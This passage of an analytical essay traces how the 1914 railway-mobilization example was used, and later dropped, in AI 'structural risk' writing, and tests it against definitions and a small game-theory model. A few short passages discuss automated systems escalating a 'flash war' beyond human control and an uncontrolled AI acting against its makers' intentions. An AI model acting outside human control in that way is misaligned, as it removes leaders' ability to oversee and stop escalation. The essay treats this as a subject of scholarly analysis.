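The railway example depends on rigidity. A government that can make a small cyber move and later withdraw it does not face the all-or-nothing choice of 1914. Gavin does not find this reassuring, since flexible tools make escalation harder to predict. An attack on command and communication systems could also blind one side, which might then assume the worst. These serious dangers come from uncertainty about what is happening, whereas a rigid timetable is dangerous even when everyone understands it.

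Mobilization in 1914 may have been harder to see, and so closer to cyber conflict, than Gavin allows. Rivals could see railway lines, but Van Evera showed that Russian and French leaders feared an enemy could use them for several days before anyone noticed. Gavin also writes that the purpose of a country's rail mobilization was fairly clear. Schelling's argument requires the purpose to be unclear, because the neighbours in it take alarm when they cannot tell defence from attack. Gavin may be thinking of the visible movement of troops to a front, and Schelling of the intentions behind it.

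Gavin concludes that the analogy is "at best, an imperfect fit". He points to a study by the consulting firm Booz Allen that looked for historical parallels to cyberattacks. The parallels it listed were nuclear nonproliferation, infectious disease, food safety, wildfires and the response to the 2004 tsunami, but not July 1914. Gavin still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because policymakers will reason by analogy whether or not historians help them.

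Gavin argues that rivalries, not railways, caused the war. His strongest warning is against the way international relations theory judges whether a weapon favours attack or defence and then ties the chance of war to the answer. This criticism applies to Jervis and, to a lesser extent, Van Evera, who gives German ambitions a large role. Gavin wants governments to study each other's political aims before each other's technology.

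Gavin accepts one part of the railway story, that armies could move much faster in 1914 than before but governments had not become better at sharing and weighing information. Adversaries had few opportunities to discuss a crisis, allies did not know each other's plans, and civilians and soldiers within one government often failed to consult each other. He thinks that counterparts of the United Nations, NATO and a national security council might have stopped the escalation, even if they had not resolved the rivalries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommend shared norms and institutions, although they and Gavin put different weight on the technology.

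### How much Zwetsloot and Dafoe borrowed

Jervis cites Schelling in his footnotes, Van Evera cites both, and Gavin cites Van Evera on the cult of the offensive. The link from these works to AI writing is less certain because Zwetsloot and Dafoe name no source for their railway passage. Gavin had also compared railways to a digital technology, but scholars with similar training could easily have made the same comparison independently.

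There is better evidence that the field as a whole influenced them. They mention the "cybersecurity dilemma", a version of the security dilemma, and their question about telling defensive from offensive actions is close to one of Jervis's two conditions. This does not prove that they took the idea from his article, because it was well known among political scientists by 2019.

Besides his studies of reputation and war, Dafoe wrote a 2019 article with Ben Garfinkel on the offence-defence balance. In 2021 Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Matthew Cebul published an article on crisis bargaining and "higher-order beliefs", or what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Schelling's mutual alarm consists of such beliefs. The 2021 article appeared too late to be a source for the railway passage, but it shows the kind of problem that interested Dafoe and Zwetsloot.

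A less obvious influence is Dafoe's 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss a claim. Dafoe had started a doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in the study of technology, and heard there that nobody serious held such a view. His teachers' generation had studied how particular people developed particular technologies, and found competing visions and dead ends that made it hard to believe the bicycle, for example, had to turn out as it did.

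Dafoe answered that both sides could be right at different scales. Someone who looks closely at a few years will see people making choices. Over longer periods and across many societies, economic and military competition narrows those choices, because groups that refuse a useful technology tend to lose to groups that adopt it. He called this theory military-economic adaptationism.

The theory explains well why strategic railways spread after Prussia's victories, but, like the avalanche comparison, it is less useful for explaining the last week of July 1914. The 2015 article probably made him readier to treat technology as a cause in history, but it is not the source of the claim about speedy, all-or-nothing decisions.

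Some of the earlier reasoning was lost when the example entered AI writing. Schelling's argument depended on reserves and land frontiers as well as railways. Jervis and Van Evera largely blamed the false belief that attackers had the advantage, and Van Evera counted railways among the things that in fact helped defenders. In the 2019 passage, the railway system itself requires the hasty decisions. This makes the example simpler and a better illustration of how technology shapes incentives, but it hides the possibility that the same railways would have been much less dangerous if governments had understood them.

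By 2019 specialists were disputing much more than the importance of railroads. Gavin had reported challenges to the older view that the war was inadvertent or came from miscalculation. He added that many international relations scholars still relied on Fritz Fischer, the West German historian best known for stressing German aggression, although historians had contested and even discredited many of Fischer's arguments. An AI researcher who read about the example in Lawfare would have learned that the role of the trains was in doubt, but not that specialists also disagreed about whether the war was inadvertent.

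## Which later AI writers kept the example and which replaced it

Structural risk became a familiar category in writing on AI after 2019, but the railway example did not spread with it. Dafoe used a different example in 2020, and several later writers explained structural risk with the example of fossil fuels. Writers on military AI did mention July 1914, but usually to make a different point.

### The combustion engine and fossil fuels

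In a 2020 essay on AI governance, Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the combustion engine, which helped produce urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. He wrote that it is hard to blame these harms on any one person's negligence or malice, and hard to find a single agent whose behaviour we could change to prevent them. The second point applies the 2019 article's test of whether changing one agent's behaviour would have prevented the harm.

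Of the four harms, sprawl and climate change come from millions of people driving for ordinary reasons, while blitzkrieg and strategic bombing were methods of war that governments chose. Nobody would excuse the German leaders who sent tanks into neighbouring countries. Dafoe presumably means that no one is to blame for the engine's effect on warfare in general, since engineers in many countries developed it for many purposes. But if blitzkrieg illustrates structural risk in spite of Hitler's intentions, then the First World War could too, even if German leaders wanted that war. Unlike the 2019 passage, the 2020 example does not depend on leaders having acted largely in self-defence.

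The essay is also better evidence of Dafoe's debt to political science than the 2019 article. He writes that technology can shift the balance between offence and defence, which can make war more tempting or make states more afraid of attack, and he cites Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma. Dafoe kept Jervis's theory but left out the 1914 example that Jervis had used to illustrate it.

Sam Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 post on structural risk follows the 2019 article closely. Clarke worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe had directed. The post reuses the Uber crash and the threat to nuclear deterrence, draws on a talk by Zwetsloot, and repeats the point that a technology can do harm even when it behaves as intended and no single actor deliberately misuses it. The 2019 article illustrated this point with the railways, while Clarke and Whittlestone use the effect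 of fossil fuels on the climate. They give no reason for the change, but it let them avoid mentioning a dispute among historians, which was an advantage in a post meant to clear up confusion.

Another forum post calls crude oil a classic example of structural risk and lists sea-level rise, belligerent petrostates, microplastics and urban air pollution among its effects. Its author defines structural risks as bad outcomes that build up from many events, so that no particular person or action is to blame. July 1914 fits that definition badly, because a few known men gave the orders within about a week. The author also draws a second lesson from fossil fuels. The economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal, but he did not foresee what would happen if it kept finding fuel to burn. People who worry mainly about misused or misaligned AI may likewise have noticed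 only the first and most obvious danger.

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) gives the idea its fullest treatment among these works and also uses the example of fossil fuels. People had burned them for thousands of years, but their spread in the nineteenth century fed the Industrial Revolution, which brought pollution, growing cities, arms industries and rising carbon dioxide. Citing Dafoe's 2020 essay, Kilian traces an indirect chain from the first coal-fired power plants and railroads to the combustion engine, and then to the military equipment of the Second World War. The chain includes railways, but the 2019 example linked them to the First World War.

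Kilian uses the First World War to make a different point, that a new capability and the right incentives can quickly change what governments are willing to do. Before Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, Kilian writes, all parties had considered such tactics unthinkable. Once Germany had used them, the others followed, and the United States was drawn into the war. Kilian sees a similar question today about fully autonomous weapons. The example includes a deliberate and widely condemned decision by one government, so it cannot show that harm can occur without misuse. Kilian adds a caution comparable to those in the 2019 article, calling direct links between technological progress and conflict "tenuous".

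In Kilian's account, the dispute over computer chips most resembles the July crisis. Chinese policy removed barriers between civilian research and the army, which increased American distrust. The United States responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and faster development of Chinese chips. Kilian calls such cycles "deleterious feedback loops" and makes them a third category, beside risks that begin with social structures and risks that begin with AI systems. Each side's precaution gives the other a reason to take another, as mobilizations did in 1914, but over years rather than days.

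### What the change of example left out

Fossil fuels are in several ways the safer example. Scientists have established that burning them warms the climate, so a writer does not need to hedge the causal claim. It is also clear that the climate would be much the same if one driver, or even one oil company, had stopped. Most drivers did not want to harm anyone. The example is weaker for the decades after the danger became known, because some of those who continued look more reckless than innocent, but a writer can choose an earlier period.

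Someone who burns coal gets the heat and leaves most of the damage to other people, which economists call an externality. This can do enormous harm even if nobody is afraid of anybody else, whereas the harm in the railway story comes from fear. A carbon tax could deal with the externality by making people pay for the damage. It is hard to see what the equivalent would have been on 30 July 1914, when each government thought it would be worse off if it didn't act.

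The two examples also suggest different kinds of AI risk. A reader who knows only the fossil fuel example will probably expect structural risks to be slow and widely spread, such as growing inequality or the gradual decay of public information. Dafoe encouraged this expectation in 2020 by describing the impacts of technology as possibly diffuse, uncertain and delayed. But the main AI example in the 2019 article was a nuclear crisis in which a government fears losing its ability to retaliate. Clarke and Whittlestone list that scenario and Kilian discusses it, but neither gives a historical case of how such a crisis might develop, which the railway example would have provided despite its problems.

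These writers did not arrive at fossil fuels independently. Clarke and Whittlestone thank Dafoe for comments on a related piece, and Kilian cites both Dafoe's essay and Clarke and Whittlestone's post. Their use of the same family of examples therefore tells us less about the wider field than three independent works would. Claims can also change when one writer cites another. Kilian cites Clarke among researchers who think most AI risks are inherently structural, although Clarke and Whittlestone reject the question of what proportion is structural.

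Pilditch (2024), another writer at Kilian's institute, uses an example about AI itself to explain structural risk in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*. The example begins with governments and companies asking language models for help with decisions about an uncertain future. The harder the problem, the more they want help and the less able they are to tell whether the advice was wrong. If they notice no errors, they trust the models more, check them less and use them for more decisions. Other organizations see this and copy them. The harm from mistakes can then grow much faster than if each organization had misused the models separately.

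Pilditch's trap begins when people use a tool for a task it cannot reliably do, and incentives then make this misuse spread. The July crisis would have suited the subject, since it is a famous case of leaders who had to judge each other's intentions with poor information. But the governments' decisions in 1914 were dangerous largely because they affected each other at once, while a ministry that takes bad advice from a language model may harm mostly its own country. Pilditch allows for the larger danger by listing the links between problems and the tendency of everyone's decisions to become alike among the trap's causes.

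### Citations without railways

Some works cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe only to define the category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2022 paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks in one sentence, with a footnote for each. The footnotes cite two of the best-known works on AI risk, Dario Amodei and others' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for accidents and Miles Brundage and others' *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Lawfare article for structural risks.

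*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also cites both the 2019 article and Kilian's paper. Neither citation is evidence that anyone adopted the railway example, because a writer can accept that there is a third kind of risk without having any view on 1914.

Dafoe's own 2022 chapter for an Oxford handbook, *AI Governance*, cites the 2019 article for the risk that competitors in a race will cut corners on safety. Dafoe extends the idea to other things of value that people might give up to stay competitive, such as privacy, equality or sustainability. The chapter lists rail transport among general purpose technologies, which many industries use and which make other inventions possible, but it does not describe the July crisis.

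Dafoe uses a mathematical model there to show how competition can make sensible leaders take terrible risks. In a war of attrition, two players keep raising the losses or danger they face until one gives up. Under standard assumptions, each player's losses average a third of the prize's value. Dafoe concludes that a leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war if they think winning a race for AI would be as great a gain over the status quo as a nuclear war would be a loss.

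The model requires no argument about what the kaiser wanted. But its result depends on assumptions about the players, and Dafoe thinks real leaders could do much worse. They may be new to this kind of contest, be overconfident, feel that their country's honour is at stake, or be unable to see how many risks the other side is taking. Several of these conditions held in July 1914. The railway example would have fit naturally in the chapter, and Dafoe's decision not to use it suggests that it was never essential to his argument.

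### Speed and the "flash war"

The same chapter describes a danger similar to the one in the railway story. AI could make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage, increasing the risk of inadvertent war. Dafoe calls such rapid escalation a "flash war", a term he takes from the military analyst Paul Scharre. Scholars had developed the concept of inadvertent war partly by studying 1914, but Dafoe's precedent for sudden acceleration is the stock-market "flash crash", in which enormous amounts of value can disappear within minutes.

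In a flash war, automated systems might react to each other before any leader knew that a crisis had begun. The flash crash is a closer match for this than the July crisis. Time was short in 1914, but a monarch or minister still had to approve every major step. The nearest equivalent to such a reaction was the attack on Liège, and even that came only after the German government had decided to mobilize.

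This difference matters for the argument about human control. Someone who thinks leaders in 1914 had too little time will want to give them more. In a flash war, more time for leaders would achieve little if the machines acted without their input. Dafoe's chapter quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who wrote in 2018 that even officials who favour keeping humans involved admit they cannot do so when a response must be instant. Danzig's *Technology roulette* (2018) is chiefly about accidents, unintended consequences and sabotage. A military pursuing superiority for its own security might lose control of complex and opaque systems, and the technology might then spread to states with lower safety standards.

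The Substack blogger robertsdavidn connects the mobilization of 1914 directly to the loss of human control. According to the blogger, Germany became "a prisoner of its plans" once Russia mobilized, because German generals believed that only their plan could bring victory and that abandoning it meant certain defeat. The blogger compares mobilization to a software program that the generals wrote but could not stop once it was running, so they lost their agency much as people fear losing theirs to an uncontrolled AI.

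The blogger's account is close to Taylor's timetable thesis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the story a prominent interpretation, but the blogger tells it as fact. The tsar's cancelled order shows that leaders could still interrupt a mobilization, at least for a day.

The software comparison also changes the point of the example. The timetables had no aims of their own, and thousands of officers and railway workers had to carry them out. But people who fear uncontrolled AI mostly worry about a system that acts against its makers' intentions, which would be an accident in the older classification. Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the railways because the technology worked. If robertsdavidn is right that the generals lost control of their own creation, the railways illustrate the kind of risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to look beyond in their 2019 article.

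In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz makes a more careful argument about speed without using July 1914. He argues that AI could make conventional war so fast that governments would fear losing before they could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by planning to launch as soon as they detected an attack, or by giving commanders advance permission to launch. Like a mobilization plan, either arrangement would commit a government to quick action before it knew the circumstances.

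But Horowitz also explains that AI software could recognize a missile launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to consider whether the warning was real. He expects the danger to depend heavily on whether a state trusts its ability to retaliate after an attack, because a government that does has less reason to take risks with automation. This resembles Schelling's view that secure weapons allow governments to wait, and it means that speed alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is.

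Horowitz takes his historical warning from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. The case suits his subject better than 1914 because it involves an automated system, a nuclear threat and only minutes to decide. However, it cannot replace the railways as an illustration of structural risk, because the danger in 1983 came from an identifiable failure in the system, and the railways in 1914 did not fail.

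### Other lessons from 1914

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the most prominent text that ties German railways to AI, uses them to warn against overconfidence. It starts from the claim that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks it has found a way to win quickly, frequently with new technology. In this account, Germany's excellent railways and strong arms industry made it overconfident, which led to the Schlieffen Plan. AI could have a similar effect if a government came to believe it could destroy an enemy's leadership in a sudden attack.

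The Brookings commentary focuses on what railways led German leaders to hope for, while the 2019 article focuses on what they led governments to fear. The commentary treats Germany as an aggressor and mentions no interlocking schedules or forced decisions. It also omits the 2019 article's hedges and doesn't mention that scholars disagree about German motives. Readers would learn nearly opposite lessons from the two accounts about the men who made the decisions. The accounts are still partly compatible, since Van Evera thought that a mistaken faith in attack produced both ambition and fear.

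The history only partly supports the Brookings account. The German timetable for beating France proved disastrously optimistic. But planners accepted the risk because they saw little hope in a long war on two fronts, so desperation may explain the plan just as well as confidence does.

Brookings supports the general claim with a long list of later wars in which somebody expected an easier victory than they got, including Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, Korea, Vietnam, Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. But the list includes only wars that happened, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a state acquires an impressive new technology and stays at peace. The commentary acknowledges that some quick victories do occur. Its narrower advice, that leaders should not expect an advantage in AI to make a war short, needs much less evidence.

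The quick-victory version of the railway story has also spread beyond writing on AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, compares satellites to nineteenth-century railways because both serve civilians as well as armies, and recalls how German planners relied on trains for surprise and a quick victory. Like two of the similarities in Gavin's chapter, this comparison concerns civilian technology with military uses in general, and it does not depend on the railways having caused the war.

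Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* comes somewhat closer to the 2019 passage, though it doesn't mention the trains. The article discusses *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. It reports historians' argument that rival blocs and uncertainty about the balance of power allowed a minor event to set off the First World War. The worry is that this could happen again when disinformation crosses borders and machine learning helps direct automated strikes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mentioned uncertainty, and Noema keeps a little of their caution by attributing the view to historians. But the article brings in technology only when discussing the present, not when explaining 1914.

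The Pentagon's AI chief, Groen, also used the commanders of 1914 to argue for adopting AI more quickly, in a talk reported by the trade publication Breaking Defense. He worried that today's armed forces have not thought through what the Information Age means for war, and compared them to commanders on both sides in 1914, who used old tactics in a world that technology was transforming. His comparison concerns how armies fought once the war had begun, so it would be just as valid if the railways had played no part in starting it.

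Groen wants the military to avoid falling behind, whereas in the railway example the fear of falling behind creates the danger. Both lessons could be right, since an army can learn new tactics in peacetime without threatening to use them in a crisis. But a writer who simply cites "1914" leaves it unclear whether new technology calls for speed or restraint.

The historian Niall Ferguson draws on the Cold War in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), although the July crisis would have suited his argument. He argues that China may act against Taiwan before the United States can exploit its lead in AI, and that the longer China waits, the greater its risk of an American cyberattack. This is the logic of preemptive or preventive war, and German leaders reasoned similarly about Russian railways. Ferguson mentions 1914 only as the year the Federal Trade Commission was founded. He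 compares the present to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the Cuban crisis of 1962, and the rivalry between AI companies to Mafia feuds.

Ferguson may have chosen the Cuban missile crisis over July 1914 because he wants the United States and China to negotiate arms control. The crisis ended without a war and the superpowers later agreed to limit their weapons, so it gives governments an example to follow, while July 1914 is mainly a warning. One weakness in his comparison is that he wants China to negotiate while it is behind, but he admits that the Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits until it had caught up.

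Even writers who look for technological parallels from around 1914 often leave out the railways. *Engines of Power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, examines how a general purpose technology changes military power, using electricity in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as its main case and submarines as a comparison. It finds that such technologies can strengthen leading militaries if they have close links to a strong industrial base. Horowitz also mentions submarines, which Robert Fulton proposed to the British Admiralty in 1815, 99 years before Germany used them in the war. The submarine represents the military technology of the period in both of these works and in Kilian.

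### How far the example spread

The table lists works that illustrate their arguments at some length and omits those that only cite the 2019 article. The last column applies only to works that draw a lesson from 1914.

| Work | Year | Example | What it illustrates | Caution about 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe's essay | 2020 | Combustion engine | Harm with no single culprit | |
| Noema | About 2021 | Uncertainty and rival blocs in 1914 | A small event can start a great war | Attributes the view to historians |
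| Whittlestone and Clarke | 2022 | Fossil fuels | Harm from technology that works and that nobody misuses | |
| Dafoe, handbook chapter | 2022 | War-of-attrition model; flash crashes | Competition and speed increase risk | |
| Kilian | 2024 | Fossil fuels; submarine warfare | Indirect effects; changing norms | |
| Pilditch | 2024 | Present-day AI advice tools | Feedback makes misuse spread | |
| Horowitz | 2026 | Soviet false alarm of 1983 | Too much trust in machines | |
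| Ferguson | 2026 | Early Cold War; the Mafia | Uncontrolled races | |
| Brookings | 2022 or later | German railways and the Schlieffen Plan | Overconfidence | None |
| robertsdavidn | Undated | Mobilization timetables of 1914 | Loss of human control | None |
| Breaking Defense, on Groen | Undated | Commanders of 1914 | Slow adaptation to technology | None |

No later writer among the sources here clearly repeats the 2019 example for its original purpose, explaining structural risk. Only Brookings and the Substack blogger apply the railways or mobilizations of 1914 to AI, and both do so for other purposes. The works that develop the idea of structural risk, including Dafoe's, use other illustrations. In his 2025 interview, for example, Dafoe used Japan's abandonment of firearms.

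The two railway texts also probably owe nothing to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Taylor's thesis had circulated for half a century, and the Schlieffen Plan is a standard topic in histories of the war, so anyone who wanted a story about rigid plans or overconfident generals could have found one without reading Lawfare. Showing that the 2019 article was the source would require a citation, or at least some of its distinctive wording, such as the claim about speedy, all-or-nothing decisions.

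Published examples are an imperfect measure of influence. Someone who reads the Lawfare article for a class, or finds it through a footnote, may think about AI differently because of the railway passage without ever mentioning it in writing. This is fairly likely because the article is a standard citation for structural risk, so the example may have many more readers than the table suggests.

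## Whether the example meets the definition of structural risk

Later writers may have replaced the railway example with fossil fuels because historians were less likely to dispute it. 1914 may also be a poor case of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe imply that such a case must meet four conditions: the technology works as intended, nobody misuses it, it pushes even competent and well-meaning leaders towards harmful choices, and changing one actor would leave the risk about the same. How well July 1914 meets these conditions depends partly on the history and partly on how one reads them.

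### Function, misuse and pressure

The trains worked as intended, but mobilization as a whole did not make anyone safer. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether "the technology" means the trains or the whole mobilization system.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorts them by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The first type, which it connects with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, covers harm for which no one in particular is mainly responsible. Its example is the stock-market flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies reacted to each other. July 1914 looks similar if the technology is all the powers' plans taken together. If the technology is only the German plan, which a single general staff wrote, the case belongs with the other five types, which depend on what a technology's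 creators intended.

Whether the example meets the misuse condition also depends on how misuse is defined. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) count any unethical use as misuse, so the answer depends entirely on the leaders' motives, and a war of conquest by rail would qualify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines misuse more narrowly, as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under that definition, it is almost impossible for a state to misuse a weapon it designed itself. The states that used the railways for war in 1914 had also planned that use, so a German general who sent trains towards Belgium was doing what the planners wanted.

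Those motives also seem to matter for the condition about competent, well-meaning leaders. Herwig's *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* argues that small groups in each capital decided on war deliberately. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of pressure on "even well-intentioned and competent" decision-makers, and "even" suggests a hypothetical test. Whatever the leaders of 1914 were like, the condition holds if good leaders in the same positions would have felt the same pressure, and some would have. A peaceful German government would still have felt pressure, though well short of compulsion, as it watched Russia prepare and knew that its own plan was becoming less workable.

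### Replacing one leader at a time

The remaining condition is the one-agent counterfactual. Shah and colleagues (2025) use it to define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or one system's alignment or safety controls. This differs slightly from the 2019 version, which concerns the level of risk. If a different minister would have prevented the war of August 1914 but left Europe as dangerous as before, the war could still count as structural in the 2019 sense, but not in the 2025 one.

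The test also needs a rule for choosing replacements, because an exceptionally virtuous person in any of these offices might have changed the outcome. The fairest replacement is probably a more cautious person who could plausibly have held the post, with everyone else unchanged.

The historian Annika Mombauer (2016) writes that Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, became convinced during the crises of 1908 to 1914 that war was unavoidable, even necessary for Germany, and continually advocated it. A calmer chief would probably not have urged Vienna to mobilize on 30 July. But Moltke had pressed for war for years without getting it, partly because the army first had to grow, so his advice alone was not decisive. Erich von Falkenhayn, the war minister, was also demanding countermeasures in the last days of July. Anyone who replaced Moltke that month would have inherited the plan to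 attack Liège and had no time to write another. A replacement several years earlier might have prepared a plan that allowed Germany to wait, which could have mattered a great deal.

A different chancellor could have done more in July itself. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg argues that the Germans kept backing Austria-Hungary because they thought Russia was bluffing, and that Bethmann Hollweg changed course only when he learned of Russia's partial mobilization. A chancellor who took Russia seriously from the start might have attached conditions to the blank cheque and given British mediation time to work. On 29 July Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told Berlin that mediation could bring Austria-Hungary "every possible satisfaction". Two days later he was prepared to promise that Britain would stay out if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal.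 The historian Luigi Albertini thought this approach might have succeeded if it had been tried six or seven days earlier.

Dale Copeland's account suggests that replacing the chancellor would have made less difference. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because 1914 might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. If the emperor and the generals shared that preference, a cautious chancellor might have been dismissed without preventing the war. Judging whether a different chancellor would have changed the outcome therefore requires deciding what German leaders wanted.

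Nicholas II had already cancelled general mobilization once, and a firmer tsar might have refused it again on 30 July, but by then Berlin was about to make its own decision. A refusal on 24 or 25 July, when the Russian government agreed on its secret preliminary measures, would have had a better chance of averting war. Pyotr Stolypin, who led the government until his assassination in 1911, had assumed that Russia absolutely had to avoid war, and his successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, largely agreed. But Trachtenberg, drawing on the historian Dominic Lieven, also describes a press and a propertied elite that urged the government to stand by the Balkan Slavs, a policy that many ministers themselves believed in.

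Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilization section, later made remarks that support both views. He wrote that the war was settled after the decisions of 24 July and that the telegrams between governments were only theatre. Trachtenberg thinks this may go too far. Dobrorolsky also remarked that war could have been avoided at the time if different men had led the Russian military. The two remarks are compatible if individuals could still change the outcome before 24 July but were much less able to afterwards.

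If Austria-Hungary's leaders had accepted a smaller settlement with Serbia, this particular war would almost certainly not have happened. But replacing those leaders means replacing several people, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe refer to one "agent", which could be a person or a government. The larger the agent, the easier it is to find one whose replacement would have prevented the harm. The new leaders would also have inherited the quarrel with Serbia. Jervis, introducing the forum, accepts that Austria-Hungary had real grievances against Serbia and some reason to think its own stability was at stake, so another incident might have led a new government to make the same decision. That would be a structural cause, but it would come from nationalism and a weakening empire, which had little to do with railways.

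The political scientist Jack Levy asked whether the outbreak was better explained by leaders' interests and the limits on their choices, or by their mismanagement of the crisis. He concluded that war was already likely when Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, given the alliances, the balance of power, leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems. Leaders had only a little room to manoeuvre, and it shrank as the crisis went on. None of the factors in Levy's list is a technology. He also takes leaders' interests as given, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe would treat a leader's motives as part of agency. So even if Levy is right that changing a single leader would have done little, his result doesn't show whether the railways mattered. To find that out, one would have to consider how likely war would have been with the same leaders but no railways.

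Any one skier can set off an avalanche, but a general war over Serbia required Austria-Hungary to attack, Russia to respond and Germany to escalate. If all three steps were necessary, changing any one of the three governments would have prevented the war. The July crisis then looks less structural under the DeepMind definition because so many governments had to take part, which is hardly what people who use the term mean.

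### The crises that ended in peace

Railways had served Europe's armies for decades by 1914, and none of the crises since 1908 had led to a general war. Because railways were also present in those earlier crises, they cannot by themselves explain why war came in 1914. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians, the moderator raised a similar puzzle, noting that historians had begun to describe the war as improbable and to stress the stability of the international system.

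These peaceful endings are good evidence against Taylor's claim that timetables made war unavoidable once a crisis had set the plans going, but very weak evidence against the 2019 article's claim that railways were a contributing factor. 1914-1918-online's *The Way to War* lists the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and threats of war in 1912–13 between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Montenegro or Russia. Counting those threats separately gives five occasions. If each had a one-in-four chance of becoming a general war, and the chances were independent, all five would have passed peacefully about 24% of the time. At one in ten the figure is 59%, and at one in two it is 3%.

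The changes that might explain why governments did not hold back in July 1914 are mostly political. In November 1912 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, pressed for military measures that Kokovtsov thought might well lead to war. According to Kokovtsov's memoirs, which Lieven thinks should be read critically, Sukhomlinov answered that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it early. Kokovtsov argued that the country was unprepared. By July 1914 he was out of office, and avoiding war was no longer the government's main priority. In Berlin, on 8 December 1912, Moltke told the emperor that war should come soon, but the navy was not ready and the emperor reluctantly agreed to wait. Both governments had therefore recently held back despite pressure from their own military men, when the railways were much the same as in July 1914.

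A defender of the railway example can reply that the mechanism had no effect until a government triggered it. In the earlier crises governments stopped short of general mobilization, so none had to respond to a neighbour's. On this account, politics explains why Russia and Germany began to prepare, and the railways explain why the crisis then moved so fast and spread so far. This is a reasonable position, but a defender who takes it gives up much of the claim about the war's outbreak and keeps mainly the claim about its scope.

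### A mobilization game

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how railways could matter in one crisis and not in another. Two states each decide whether to wait or mobilize, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows how bad each outcome is for one of them.

| | The other state waits | The other state mobilizes |
|---|---|---|
| This state waits | 0 | b |
| This state mobilizes | a | c |

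A state loses nothing if peace holds. It loses a if it mobilizes first, c if both states mobilize at the same time, and b if the other state mobilizes first. Mobilizing second is worse than mobilizing together, so b is larger than c.

Let p be the probability, in this state's judgement, that the other will mobilize. Waiting then costs pb on average, and mobilizing costs (1 − p)a + pc. Mobilizing is cheaper when

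p > a / (a + b − c).

With a = 6, b = 12 and c = 8, the threshold is 6/10, so a government mobilizes only if it thinks the probability that the other will mobilize is above 0.6. If faster railways make it more dangerous to be late, so that b rises to 20, the threshold falls to 6/18, or one third. Two governments that each see an even chance of the other mobilizing would have stayed at peace in the first case and gone to war in the second, although neither has become more aggressive or more frightened.

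This is the purest structural reading, and it may also explain why the earlier crises did not lead to war. Railways lower the threshold, but they do not determine p. If each government was fairly confident in 1911 that the other would wait, p could have stayed below even a low threshold.

Speed does not always lower the threshold, though, because fast trains on both sides can make a head start worth more or less. A state that detects its rival's preparations quickly and can catch up loses little by being second. If b is only 9, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. Germany would lose little by being second if, as Falkenhayn apparently believed, it could start days after Russia and still finish first.

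States can also differ in a. Russian mobilization did not begin with an attack, so Russian leaders may have thought mobilizing first would do them little harm. If they put a at 2, with b at 12 and c at 8, their threshold was one third, compared with 0.6 for a more cautious neighbour. If so, they underestimated a, because Germany was likely to respond with war.

Underestimates like this one lead to the organizational reading. In one version, the staff fails to give the leader an option it could have prepared. Suppose a partial mobilization would cost 1 if the other state waits and 9 if it mobilizes. With the original numbers, a leader would choose partial mobilization when p is between 1/4 and 5/6, and full mobilization only above 5/6. If the staff has prepared no such plan, the leader can only wait or mobilize fully, and will mobilize once p passes 0.6. In the other version, the staff misreports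 the costs. If b is really 9 but the generals say 20, the leader mobilizes once p passes 1/3, although the correct threshold is 0.86. Van Evera's argument about the faith in attack is similar, except that much of Europe held the mistaken belief, so the generals were not its only source.

In the deliberate reading, a is negative because mobilizing first brings a gain, perhaps a quick victory over a rival. Mobilizing is then better if the other state waits, and it is also better if the other state mobilizes, because c is less than b. The leader therefore mobilizes at any value of p.

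| Reading | What distinguishes it in the game | What would keep the leader from mobilizing |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | a is positive, and speed lowers the threshold by raising b | A believable sign that the other state will wait |
| Organizational | An option is missing, or the staff misreports a, b or c | A prepared alternative or a better estimate |
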